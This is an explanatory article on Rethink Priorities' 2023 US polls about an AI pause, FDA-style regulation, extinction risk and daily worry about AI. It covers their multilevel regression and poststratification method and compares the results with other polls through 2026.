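# Rethink Priorities' US polls on AI risk and an AI pause

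## The survey team and how it estimates national opinion

Rethink Priorities is a US nonprofit think tank that studies how money and effort can do the most good, in fields including animal welfare, global health and artificial intelligence. In spring 2023, its survey team polled American adults about a pause in advanced AI research, government regulation of AI, the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and how much they worried about AI in daily life. The polls found more support than opposition for a pause and for regulation, but fairly little daily worry. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform, so the national percentages depend as much on a statistical model as on their answers.

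### The organisation and its people

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 and ran it together until Davis became sole chief executive. The organisation had more than 60 staff when it announced the change. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most cost-effective ways of helping others. Rethink Priorities says that most of its survey team's work is unpublished and privately commissioned, mainly by effective altruist organisations and longtermist ones, which are concerned above all with humanity's long-run future. In its first five years it carried out over 200 tailored surveys and data analyses for organisations that build communities around such priorities. The June 2023 poll also included three further questions on AI, and the team held back the answers for private analysis.

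David Moss and Jamie Elsey wrote both of the main 2023 reports. Moss studied philosophy at Cambridge and does academic research in moral psychology. He is now the organisation's principal research director. Elsey ran the analyses and drew the graphs. He did a doctorate in clinical psychology at the University of Amsterdam, where he investigated new treatments for anxiety disorders. He is now a senior research advisor. William McAuliffe, a psychologist with training in quantitative methods, helped develop the April questionnaire and interpret its results. Rethink Priorities now lists him as a senior research manager in its animal welfare department.

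Wildeford reviewed drafts of both reports. He has since become head of policy at the AI Policy Network. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the network seeks bipartisan support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence. Willem Sleegers, previously an assistant professor of social psychology at Tilburg University, worked with Moss on a follow-up study in the summer of 2023 and produced its plots. He now describes himself on his Bluesky profile as a methodologist at Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office.

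### What the polls were about

Two public appeals prompted the 2023 polls. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In the polls, "a pause" refers to this proposal. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent figures in the AI industry and AI research. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign the CAIS statement without favouring a pause or any other policy.

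| Poll | Fielded | Respondents | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 14 April | 2,523 sampled, 2,444 analysed | Pause, regulation, extinction, worry |
| June 2023 | 2–3 June | 2,503 sampled, 2,407 analysed | CAIS statement, extinction, worry |
| Follow-up on disagreement | Summer 2023 | 1,101 recruited, 342 answers coded | Why people reject the CAIS statement |
| Pulse 2024 | July–September 2024 | 4,890 analysed | Charitable giving and causes, including AI |
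| Pulse 2025 | February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | The same, second wave |

The date of the first poll is not quite certain. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) gives 14 April throughout. The version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the main text and methodology. The discrepancy matters little for the estimates, since both dates fall after the open letter and before the CAIS statement.

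In the April poll, which was partly a replication, Elsey and Moss reworded several questions from recent surveys by YouGov, Monmouth University and Harris-MITRE to see whether the earlier findings would hold. In the follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new set of people to explain their answers in their own words, then grouped the disagreeing respondents' explanations by theme. They did not adjust that sample to match the population, so its percentages describe only 342 people and are not national estimates.

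Pulse is a larger, repeated survey that the team began in 2024, mainly to track attitudes to philanthropy. It continues to ask the 2023 question about everyday worry.

### Recruiting the respondents

The team recruited its 2023 respondents on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. They are an opt-in sample because they chose to join the platform and then to take this survey. A panel like the Pew Research Center's (2025) is instead recruited by drawing home addresses at random from the whole country and inviting the people who live there. Nearly every American adult has some chance of being selected that way, and a pollster who knows those chances can calculate how far a sample is likely to differ from the population. The same calculation isn't possible for a Prolific sample, because nobody knows the chance that a given American has joined the site.

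Self-selection would bias the results most if people with strong views about AI sought out the survey. To prevent that, the team advertised it only as "A survey about current attitudes", and respondents learned the subject after opening it. The April survey paid £0.75 for about five minutes and the June survey £0.60 for about four, or £9 an hour in both cases. Respondents had to be adults living in the United States. The team set no quotas for groups such as older people or Republicans, and instead adjusted for imbalances statistically afterwards.

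Each questionnaire contained two attention checks, one at the beginning and one among the demographic questions near the end, and the team dropped anyone who failed either. Between sampling and analysis, the April poll lost 79 respondents and the June poll lost 96, under 4% each time, including people who did not consent or did not finish.

For the first wave of *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities moved from Prolific to the panels of CloudResearch, another recruiting company, and this time set quotas for age, sex, race, income, region, education and party. The raw data were of much lower quality than Prolific's. Of the 8,034 people who began the survey, 5,627 got past the first attention checks without quitting. Software checks for bots, duplicates and fraud reduced the sample to 5,207, and a last screening for people who repeatedly claimed to recognise things that do not exist left 4,890.

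Attention checks catch people who are not reading the questions, but they don't catch pseudo-opinions, which are answers that people make up on the spot without having held a view before. In Pulse, about 8% of people said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the team had invented. Most Americans had given little thought to a pause in AI training by April 2023, and Elsey and Moss worried that some of the answers they collected were pseudo-opinions.

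### From the sample to the country

People who answer surveys on Prolific are not representative of the American population. In the follow-up study, half of the respondents who disagreed with the CAIS statement were 30 or younger, though this overstates how much the sample skewed young, because young people were also more likely to disagree. To correct for such imbalances, the team used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models how answers vary with people's characteristics and then averages the predictions, weighting each group by its known share of the population.

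Poststratification, the second step, is the easier to grasp. Take an invented sample in which 70% of respondents are younger people, 40% of whom support some policy, and 30% are older people, 60% of whom support it. The raw figure for support is 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 60 = 46%. Now suppose the census shows that younger people make up only 55% of the population and older people 45%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 60 = 49%. Nobody's answer has changed; the older group merely counts for as much as it should. With more groups the rule stays the same:

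national estimate = sum over all groups of (share of population × predicted answer in the group)

Dividing respondents by many traits at once leaves too few people in each group. Two sexes, five racial categories, six age brackets, five levels of schooling and 51 states and districts would make 15,300 combinations, more than six for every respondent in the April poll. Most would contain nobody, and many of the rest would contain a single person, whose answer would have to represent everyone with the same traits.

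Multilevel regression deals with this through partial pooling: it pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall pattern, and pulls harder the fewer respondents the group has. A linear approximation shows how. Let *n* be the number of respondents in a group, *ȳ* their average answer and *μ* the overall average. Let *σ*² be the variance of individual answers within a group and *τ*² the variance between the true averages of different groups. Then

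group estimate = [ (*n*/*σ*²) × *ȳ* + (1/*τ*²) × *μ* ] ÷ [ (*n*/*σ*²) + (1/*τ*²) ]

The estimate for each group is an average of the group's own answers and the overall mean, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose the overall mean is 50%, so individual yes-or-no answers have a variance of about 0.25, and the variance between groups is 0.01, so groups typically differ from the mean by about ten points. If all four people in a group say yes, their answers have a weight of 4/0.25 = 16, compared with 1/0.01 = 100 for the overall mean, and the estimate is (16 × 1 + 100 × 0.5)/116, or about 57%. If 60% of a group of 400 say yes, the weight of their answers rises to 1,600 and the estimate is (1,600 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5)/1,700, or about 59%. The group's answers and the overall mean have equal weight when the group has 25 respondents.

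The real model is more elaborate. It estimates the variance between groups from the data and uses many characteristics at once, so it can pull the estimate for a group with few respondents towards what the group's other characteristics would predict instead of towards one national mean. Elsey and Moss included each respondent's state (or the District of Columbia), region, age bracket, education, household income, sex, race and party identification. They added interactions between sex and race and between education and age, which allow the effect of education, for instance, to differ between the young and the old. They also included the Republican share of the state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. The 2,444 respondents average only 48 per state or district, and with the vote share included, the model can estimate opinion in a small state partly from states that voted similarly.

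Partial pooling can distort the breakdowns by subgroup, because the model smooths away part of the difference when a small group really does hold unusual views. This is more of a problem for a single small state, where the estimate depends largely on the model, than for men or women, where each estimate draws on a great many answers.

The team took the population shares from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, which shows how many adults have each combination of the demographic characteristics. That survey has no question about party, so the team fitted a second multilevel regression to data from the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey run from Harvard, to predict party identification from demographics. It used the predictions to divide each demographic group into Democrats, Republicans and others. The party shares in the table are therefore estimates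 themselves, and they date from about two and a half years before the polls.

The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution over plausible values for each estimate. The team reports the mean of that distribution and its 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability. In June, for example, the team estimated that 13% of adults would put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%. Unlike most polls, the reports give no overall margin of error, because the intervals differ by question and group. The Pew Research Center (2026), by comparison, gives a margin of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for a survey of 3,488 adults.

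### What the model cannot repair

MRP assumes that, within each demographic group, people on Prolific answer as people off it would have, and the survey data cannot test this. A 45-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree who fills in surveys for pay may well know more about AI tools than a neighbour of the same age, education and party who does not. If Prolific members were five points more favourable to a pause than otherwise identical Americans, the national estimate would be about five points too high. A larger sample would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this most plainly in its account of Pulse, where it warns that the full uncertainty is greater than the statistical margins.

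Elsey and Moss defend the method by citing *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). In that paper, Wei Wang and colleagues applied MRP to an opt-in poll of Xbox players, most of them young men, and produced forecasts of the 2012 presidential election in line with those of leading analysts. The precedent is impressive but applies only in part. Votes closely follow party and demographics, so correcting for demographics removes most of the error. In April 2023, however, worry about AI varied little between demographic groups, and support for a pause did not differ by party. Reweighting by demographics therefore changes the estimate little, and whatever else sets Prolific users apart still affects it. Election forecasts can also be checked against the actual result, but there has never been a full count of national opinion on a pause.

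The team checked one such difference by asking respondents how often they used the internet, since an online poll might overrepresent heavy users. It could not include the answers in the MRP model, so it used them in a conventional weighting of the sample that counted infrequent users for more. Rethink Priorities reported that the two sets of estimates differed little, if at all, and that the same check in June gave the same result. In April Elsey and Moss also compared frequent and infrequent users, holding other characteristics constant. Where the two groups differed, infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample with too many heavy users would, if anything, understate public concern.

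Online polls cannot reach adults who never go online, a group Pew put at about 7% of the population in 2021. The April poll estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Assuming those figures hold for the 93% who are online, national support would be about 47% (0.93 × 51) if none of the offline adults support a pause, and about 54% if all of them do. Support would fall slightly below half if fewer than about 37% of offline adults favoured a pause, but supporters would still clearly outnumber opponents.

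These bounds cover only people who are entirely offline, not the much larger number of Americans who use the internet every day but have never joined Prolific. The internet-use check does not resolve that gap either, because people who seldom go online but take surveys on Prolific are unusual among infrequent users. The survey also missed adults who cannot comfortably read English, because the team offered it only in English.

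The team switched survey platforms from Prolific in 2023 to CloudResearch in 2024, which could account for part of any change in results between those years. It adjusted the samples to nearly the same demographic targets, but respondents on the two platforms may differ in ways the census doesn't measure. The April and June 2023 polls, seven weeks apart, used the same platform and model, so a comparison between them avoids this problem.

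## Support for a pause, for regulation and for the extinction statement

### The pause question and its wording

On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the pause proposed in the open letter. YouGov told them that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov (2023) found that 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

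Wildeford thought highly of the poll but objected to this question because it mentioned a thousand leaders in favour of a pause and nobody against one. He expected this to push respondents towards saying yes, and wanted a question that gave both sides.

YouGov soon tested the effect of the wording. From 7 to 11 April it polled another 1,000 adult citizens, asking each of them one of three questions chosen at random. The first was about a six-month pause and gave no background, and the second repeated the wording of 3 April. The third added that critics believed the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits. The results were so close that YouGov concluded wording had little effect, at least for these versions.

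In their April poll, Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". They wanted to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

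| Poll and wording (2023) | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: 1,000 leaders in favour | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no background | 58% | 23% | 19% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: 1,000 leaders in favour | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: 1,000 leaders and critics | 60% | 21% | 19% | 74% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April: leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

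(YouGov's own article differs by a point in places, with 57% to 22% for the question without background and 60% to 20% for the one with critics.)

Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral wording might explain the lower support. YouGov's third version counts against this, since it also mentioned opposition and 60% of respondents were still in favour. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is around seven points, so mentioning the critics could have lowered support by as much as eight points without YouGov detecting it. That version also still cited the thousand leaders and mentioned only unnamed critics, whereas Rethink Priorities cited technology leaders on both sides. Elsey and Moss could be right, but nobody has tested the two wordings on comparable groups at the same time.

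The answer options probably also contributed to the difference. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, while YouGov offered degrees of support and opposition and an option for people who were unsure. A neutral option draws people away from both sides, so it could explain some of the lower support but not the higher opposition. Its effect also can't have been very large, because 24% took neither side in the April poll, compared with 19% in YouGov's version with critics.

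The two companies' panels may also differ in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other people to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one and less likely to be unsure. If Prolific has a larger share of such users than the population does, the April poll would have recorded extra opposition. Results can also move without any change of wording. Between YouGov's two polls, support on the original question fell from 69% to 61% in about a week. The second poll covered citizens instead of all adults and asked about human extinction before asking about the pause instead of afterward. That eight-point drop is nearly as large as the nine-point gap between YouGov's version with critics and the April poll.

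The AI Policy Institute and YouGov got a result closer to the Rethink Priorities figure. In their poll, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. AI Impacts, a research group that collected such polls, described the AI Policy Institute as an organisation that advocates caution, and noted that Rethink Priorities might also have an agenda. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in all of these polls.

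### Regulation, and good against harm

The April poll also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Elsey and Moss estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed.

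Wording can't explain much of that gap. Events might, because OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls and the open letter followed soon after. But in a Harris-MITRE poll of 2,050 adults in November 2022, 82% had already favoured government regulation, so support was not simply rising from a low base. That question was broader, and some people who want AI regulated may dislike the idea of an agency like the FDA.

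The results differed much more from Monmouth's on whether AI would do more good or more harm. In the April 2023 poll, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Elsey and Moss called this their most substantial departure from earlier polls and were unsure of the cause.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that Monmouth had polled earlier and had only 805 respondents. Sample size is a weak explanation, since random error on Monmouth's 9% would be about two points. Its other suggestions are more convincing. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may call to mind hostile machines more than useful software. Rethink Priorities also offered more levels of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way had less reason to choose the middle. But even if the 27-point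 drop in the middle option had all gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would rise only to 36%.

A more optimistic sample also wouldn't explain both gaps between Rethink Priorities' results and Monmouth's. In the April poll, people who expected AI to do good were less likely to want regulation, so a more optimistic sample should have shown less support for regulation than Monmouth's. Support in Rethink Priorities' sample was 15 points higher.

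### Who supported a pause

Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition for a pause in every subgroup they examined. Women supported a pause more than men did, and men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose one. Support was highest among the oldest respondents.

Women were also more supportive of regulation than men and less likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. But they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so their greater caution doesn't seem to come from a stronger belief that it will.

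Support for a pause did not clearly differ by party, but Democrats favoured FDA-style regulation more than Republicans and independents did. Elsey and Moss suggested that respondents may have imagined AI companies imposing a pause on themselves, which would not raise the usual partisan argument about government. Democrats and Republicans were more optimistic about AI than independents, mainly because independents more often chose the neutral answer.

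Elsey and Moss used a regression to estimate how support for a pause varied with each attitude, holding the other attitudes at the sample's median and controlling for characteristics such as age, sex, education and party. Support was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. They were also more likely to oppose regulation, but views on regulation were not robustly linked to worry or to the perceived likelihood of extinction.

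These are associations in a single survey, and they don't show that fear of extinction led anyone to support a pause. Some respondents' general liking or dislike of AI may have shaped all their answers.

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed respondents the CAIS statement and asked each of them whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. It asked both questions because people might accept a claim without wanting to back a public appeal, or the reverse. It varied the order of the questions and whether the answer options started with the positive or the negative end.

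Nearly the same majority agreed with the extinction statement as supported it. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. The main difference was that more people were neutral on support (18%) than on agreement (12%). Some people who disagreed with the statement apparently did not mind others making it.

Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although a majority of every age group supported it. Support for the pause followed a similar pattern, with the oldest respondents most in favour. The pattern is a little surprising, because in April older people were less likely to think AI would cause extinction.

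Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies, and that others might support concrete safety measures while rejecting the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Why some people disagreed

For the follow-up study of people who rejected the statement, Moss and Sleegers recruited only respondents who had not taken part in the team's earlier AI surveys. Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and Moss reviewed his work and coded the comments a second time. One comment could count towards several themes.

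| Theme | Share of the 342 | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not a threat at present |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, and can regulate it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to be dangerous |
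| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |

Bush and Moss coded only what people wrote. A comment that AI was "nothing to worry about" would not count under "not extinction", even though its writer probably doubted that AI would cause extinction. The shares therefore show which reasons came to mind and understate how many people held each belief.

Many of the comments about other priorities objected to the statement's comparison of AI with other threats. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who objects to the comparison may still want the government to do something about AI, and Moss and Sleegers thought the comparison might provoke a backlash. Their data can't settle this because they did not show anyone a version without the comparison.

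The argument that AI was not yet dangerous and the argument about other priorities appeared together in 7.9% of the comments, more than any other pair. One respondent recalled writing a school or college paper on the dangers of AI in 1984, and another said they could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Moss and Sleegers were struck by how many people treated the weakness of current AI as enough reason not to worry. Not worrying about AI for that reason requires further premises, such as that AI will improve slowly or that there will be time to respond once it becomes dangerous, and few respondents stated any.

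Comments about benefits were more mixed. Some people thought AI needed control but would improve daily life, some thought it could help humanity survive, and some just disliked the pessimism.

When respondents were split at their median age of 30, 43.3% of the younger group mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older group. The younger group's odds of doing so were about twice as high, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0027). Older respondents were somewhat more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% to 19.1%), but that difference was only barely statistically significant. Moss and Sleegers had not predicted either difference and recommended checking both in a larger sample.

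These shares are unweighted, and the 36% who cited other priorities make up only about 11% of all respondents, including those who did not disagree. A more serious problem is that people often don't know why they hold a view, so the reasons they give may be rationalisations. A respondent who wrote that climate change was more urgent might still reject the statement if climate change were solved.

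### Polls on pausing and regulating AI in 2025 and 2026

Later polls asked different questions, so their percentages can't be combined with those from 2023 to show a trend. The question most similar to the 2023 pause question comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter. In a survey the institute published in October 2025, 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, according to its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This pause is stricter than the one in the 2023 polls because it has no six-month limit and depends on proof of safety.

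In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both a pause and slow development, so many respondents may have been expressing the same general caution in both answers.

In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so the 68% figure doesn't measure support for a pause without the ban.

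Polls give a different impression when they offer an option between stopping AI development and continuing as before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans polled in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules. A majority for a pause in a yes-or-no question may therefore include many people who would choose a milder policy if it were offered.

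Questions about speed have found large majorities for caution:

- In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported on an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted them to go quickly, even at the price of mistakes.
- In December 2025, a Fox News poll gave registered voters a stronger reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 still preferred a careful approach.
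- In February 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%, with 19% content with the pace and 2% wanting it faster.
- In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of 2,140 adults chose "too quickly", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

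The last two polls are an especially useful check on the 2023 results because both organisations recruit their panels by random sampling. But a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government or the companies to halt it. The party gap in the AP-NORC poll contrasts with the April 2023 poll, where Democrats and Republicans favoured a pause about equally.

In a spring poll of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 48% said AI should be "much more" regulated and 27% said "somewhat more", while 4% wanted less regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68% said too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The overall figure was 65% in February–March. The closest match to the FDA question is in the Future of Life Institute's 2025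 survey, where 73% wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", about the same share as favoured slow development. That is close to the 70% of April 2023, although the newer question specified extensive testing before deployment.

Americans look much more pessimistic about AI's effects than they did in the April 2023 poll. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Over the same period, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

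## How likely Americans thought extinction was, and how much they worried

### Why the team replaced the word "concerned"

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss thought respondents might have been judging how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought made them. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could still be "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad.

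The team therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately. It asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. In April, 28% worried at least "a fair amount", well below the 46% who had told YouGov they were concerned. The worry question covered every kind of harm, from lost jobs to extinction, which by itself should have produced a higher figure. The figure was probably lower because the question mentioned daily life, and many people who call a danger concerning when a pollster raises it seldom think about it otherwise.

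In Elsey and Moss's regression, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry. Thinking extinction likely within 50 years had a weaker link with worry, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people had the weakest of the three. Elsey and Moss suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on it more because they can do something about it. Another explanation they offered is that the question about good and harm covers every kind of complaint about AI, so it would naturally match general worry best.

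### Three ways of asking about extinction

| Poll (2023) | Question about extinction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | How likely AI is to cause it, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The single likeliest cause | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |
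| Rethink Priorities, June | Percentage chance from AI by 2100 | Most common answer about 1%, median 15%, mean 26% |

Elsey and Moss set time limits because YouGov's respondents might have been thinking of the very distant future. Someone who expected a disaster in 300 years could call extinction likely in YouGov's poll and "not at all likely" in theirs. The answer options differed too, and some of YouGov's "somewhat likely" group might have chosen "only slightly likely" if YouGov had offered it.

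In the same poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, including 10% who believed it already was. Only 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 45% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass people but not to wipe them out in that time.

When respondents had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, they chose AI least often of the five specific causes. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change (27%), an asteroid impact (9%) and a pandemic (8%). Republicans were a little more likely than Democrats to choose AI (6% to 3%), apparently because far fewer Republicans chose climate change.

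Respondents could choose only one danger, so the poll didn't show how many would have ranked AI second. In the forum discussion of the poll, Rethink Priorities acknowledged that many might have done so, which would give AI a much higher overall position. In principle, all of the 96% who didn't choose AI could have ranked it second. But AI also ranked fairly low in polls that let people judge each danger separately. YouGov's respondents rated it a less likely cause of extinction than an asteroid, though more likely than alien invasion or infertility. The polling company Public First asked 2,052 people about seven dangers in March 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until 2024. AI came last as a threat to civilisation, although 28% saw a real risk that it could cause a breakdown.

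In June, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead. A made-up example shows how the mean, median and most common answer can differ widely. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83%. The most common answer is 1%, the median (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers) is 15%, and the mean is 26%. The three highest answers raise the mean because they make up almost three-quarters of the total. If the last person said 43% instead of 83%, the mean would fall to 22%, while the median and the most common answer would stay the same.

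The real answers were skewed in the same way, so a headline saying that the average American saw a 26% chance of extinction would have been misleading. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution. It also compared the public's answers with estimates collected by the blogger Scott Alexander. These ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. They included a survey of AI researchers with a median of around 5–10%. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public's views were not obviously different from the experts', but the expert estimates varied so widely that almost any answer would have been close to one of them.

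It is also unclear how literally to take the percentages. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not understand what the probabilities imply and that the answer options could strongly affect their responses. Public First's March poll suggests this effect can be large. Its median was 1%, even though it asked about a slightly longer period, extinction from advanced AI within a hundred years. 1% was the third-lowest of six options, which may have made very small chances seem like normal answers.

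Verbal answers have a similar problem, because many people probably use "not at all likely" for a small chance as well as for none. Rethink Priorities reported in June that 66% of adults had called extinction "not at all likely" in April, but didn't specify whether this was within 10 or 50 years. In June, only 13% put the chance at exactly zero, though that question used a different time limit, 2100.

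### Whether people hid their views

Social desirability bias could distort these answers in either direction. Some people might keep quiet about a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, and others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. In April, Elsey and Moss tested for this by asking respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. People who won't admit to an embarrassing belief may still be willing to attribute it to others.

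About two-thirds (64%) put the share at 20% or less, and the most common answer was between 0% and 10%. Respondents chose from ranges, so Elsey and Moss estimated the averages by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 100%. The mean guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held the belief themselves.

Some people may therefore have hidden their belief, but Elsey and Moss pointed out that respondents might instead have overestimated how alarmed others were, or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. Random errors would also raise the mean, because if the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high. The median is less sensitive to wild guesses, and it was only four points above the measured share. The reasoning also has a problem, because if people did keep the belief to themselves, others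 would have little way of knowing how common it was.

A British survey the following year gave another hint that people might be reluctant to name AI. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), 1,452 adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. An estimated 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. Only 38% picked climate change from that list, partly because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen fewer causes each.

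Elsey and Moss tentatively offered two explanations for AI's higher share on the list. The idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but fear looking silly until a pollster presents it as an acceptable answer. Only the second would be social desirability bias, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

### Everyday worry from 2023 to 2025

The worry question is the only one of these that the team has repeated over several years. The table gives the estimated percentage of US adults choosing each answer.

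| Poll | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot | Nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27 | 44 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| June 2023 | 24 | 44 | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| July–September 2024 | 19 | 41 | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| February–April 2025 | 19 | 37 | 29 | about 15 for both | |

The share worrying only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 to 68% in June, 60% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. (Rethink Priorities' June report gives 71% for April, a difference small enough to come from rounding.)

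To measure the shift across the whole scale, the team used the probability of superiority, the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from another, with ties counted as half. If A is a person from the later poll and B a person from the earlier one, then

probability of superiority = (pairs where A > B + 0.5 × pairs where A = B) ÷ all pairs

Suppose that in an earlier poll one person answers "not at all" and another "only a little bit", and that in a later poll one person answers "only a little bit" and another "a fair amount". Pairing each later person with each earlier one gives four pairs. The later person worries more in three pairs and equally in one. A tie counts as half, so the probability of superiority is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither group tended to worry more.

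The value for June 2023 against April 2023 was 0.52, with an uncertainty range that included no change. Compared with April 2023, it was 0.58 for the 2024 poll and 0.59 for the 2025 poll. Between 2024 and 2025 it was only 0.51, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.52, so most of the rise had happened by the summer of 2024.

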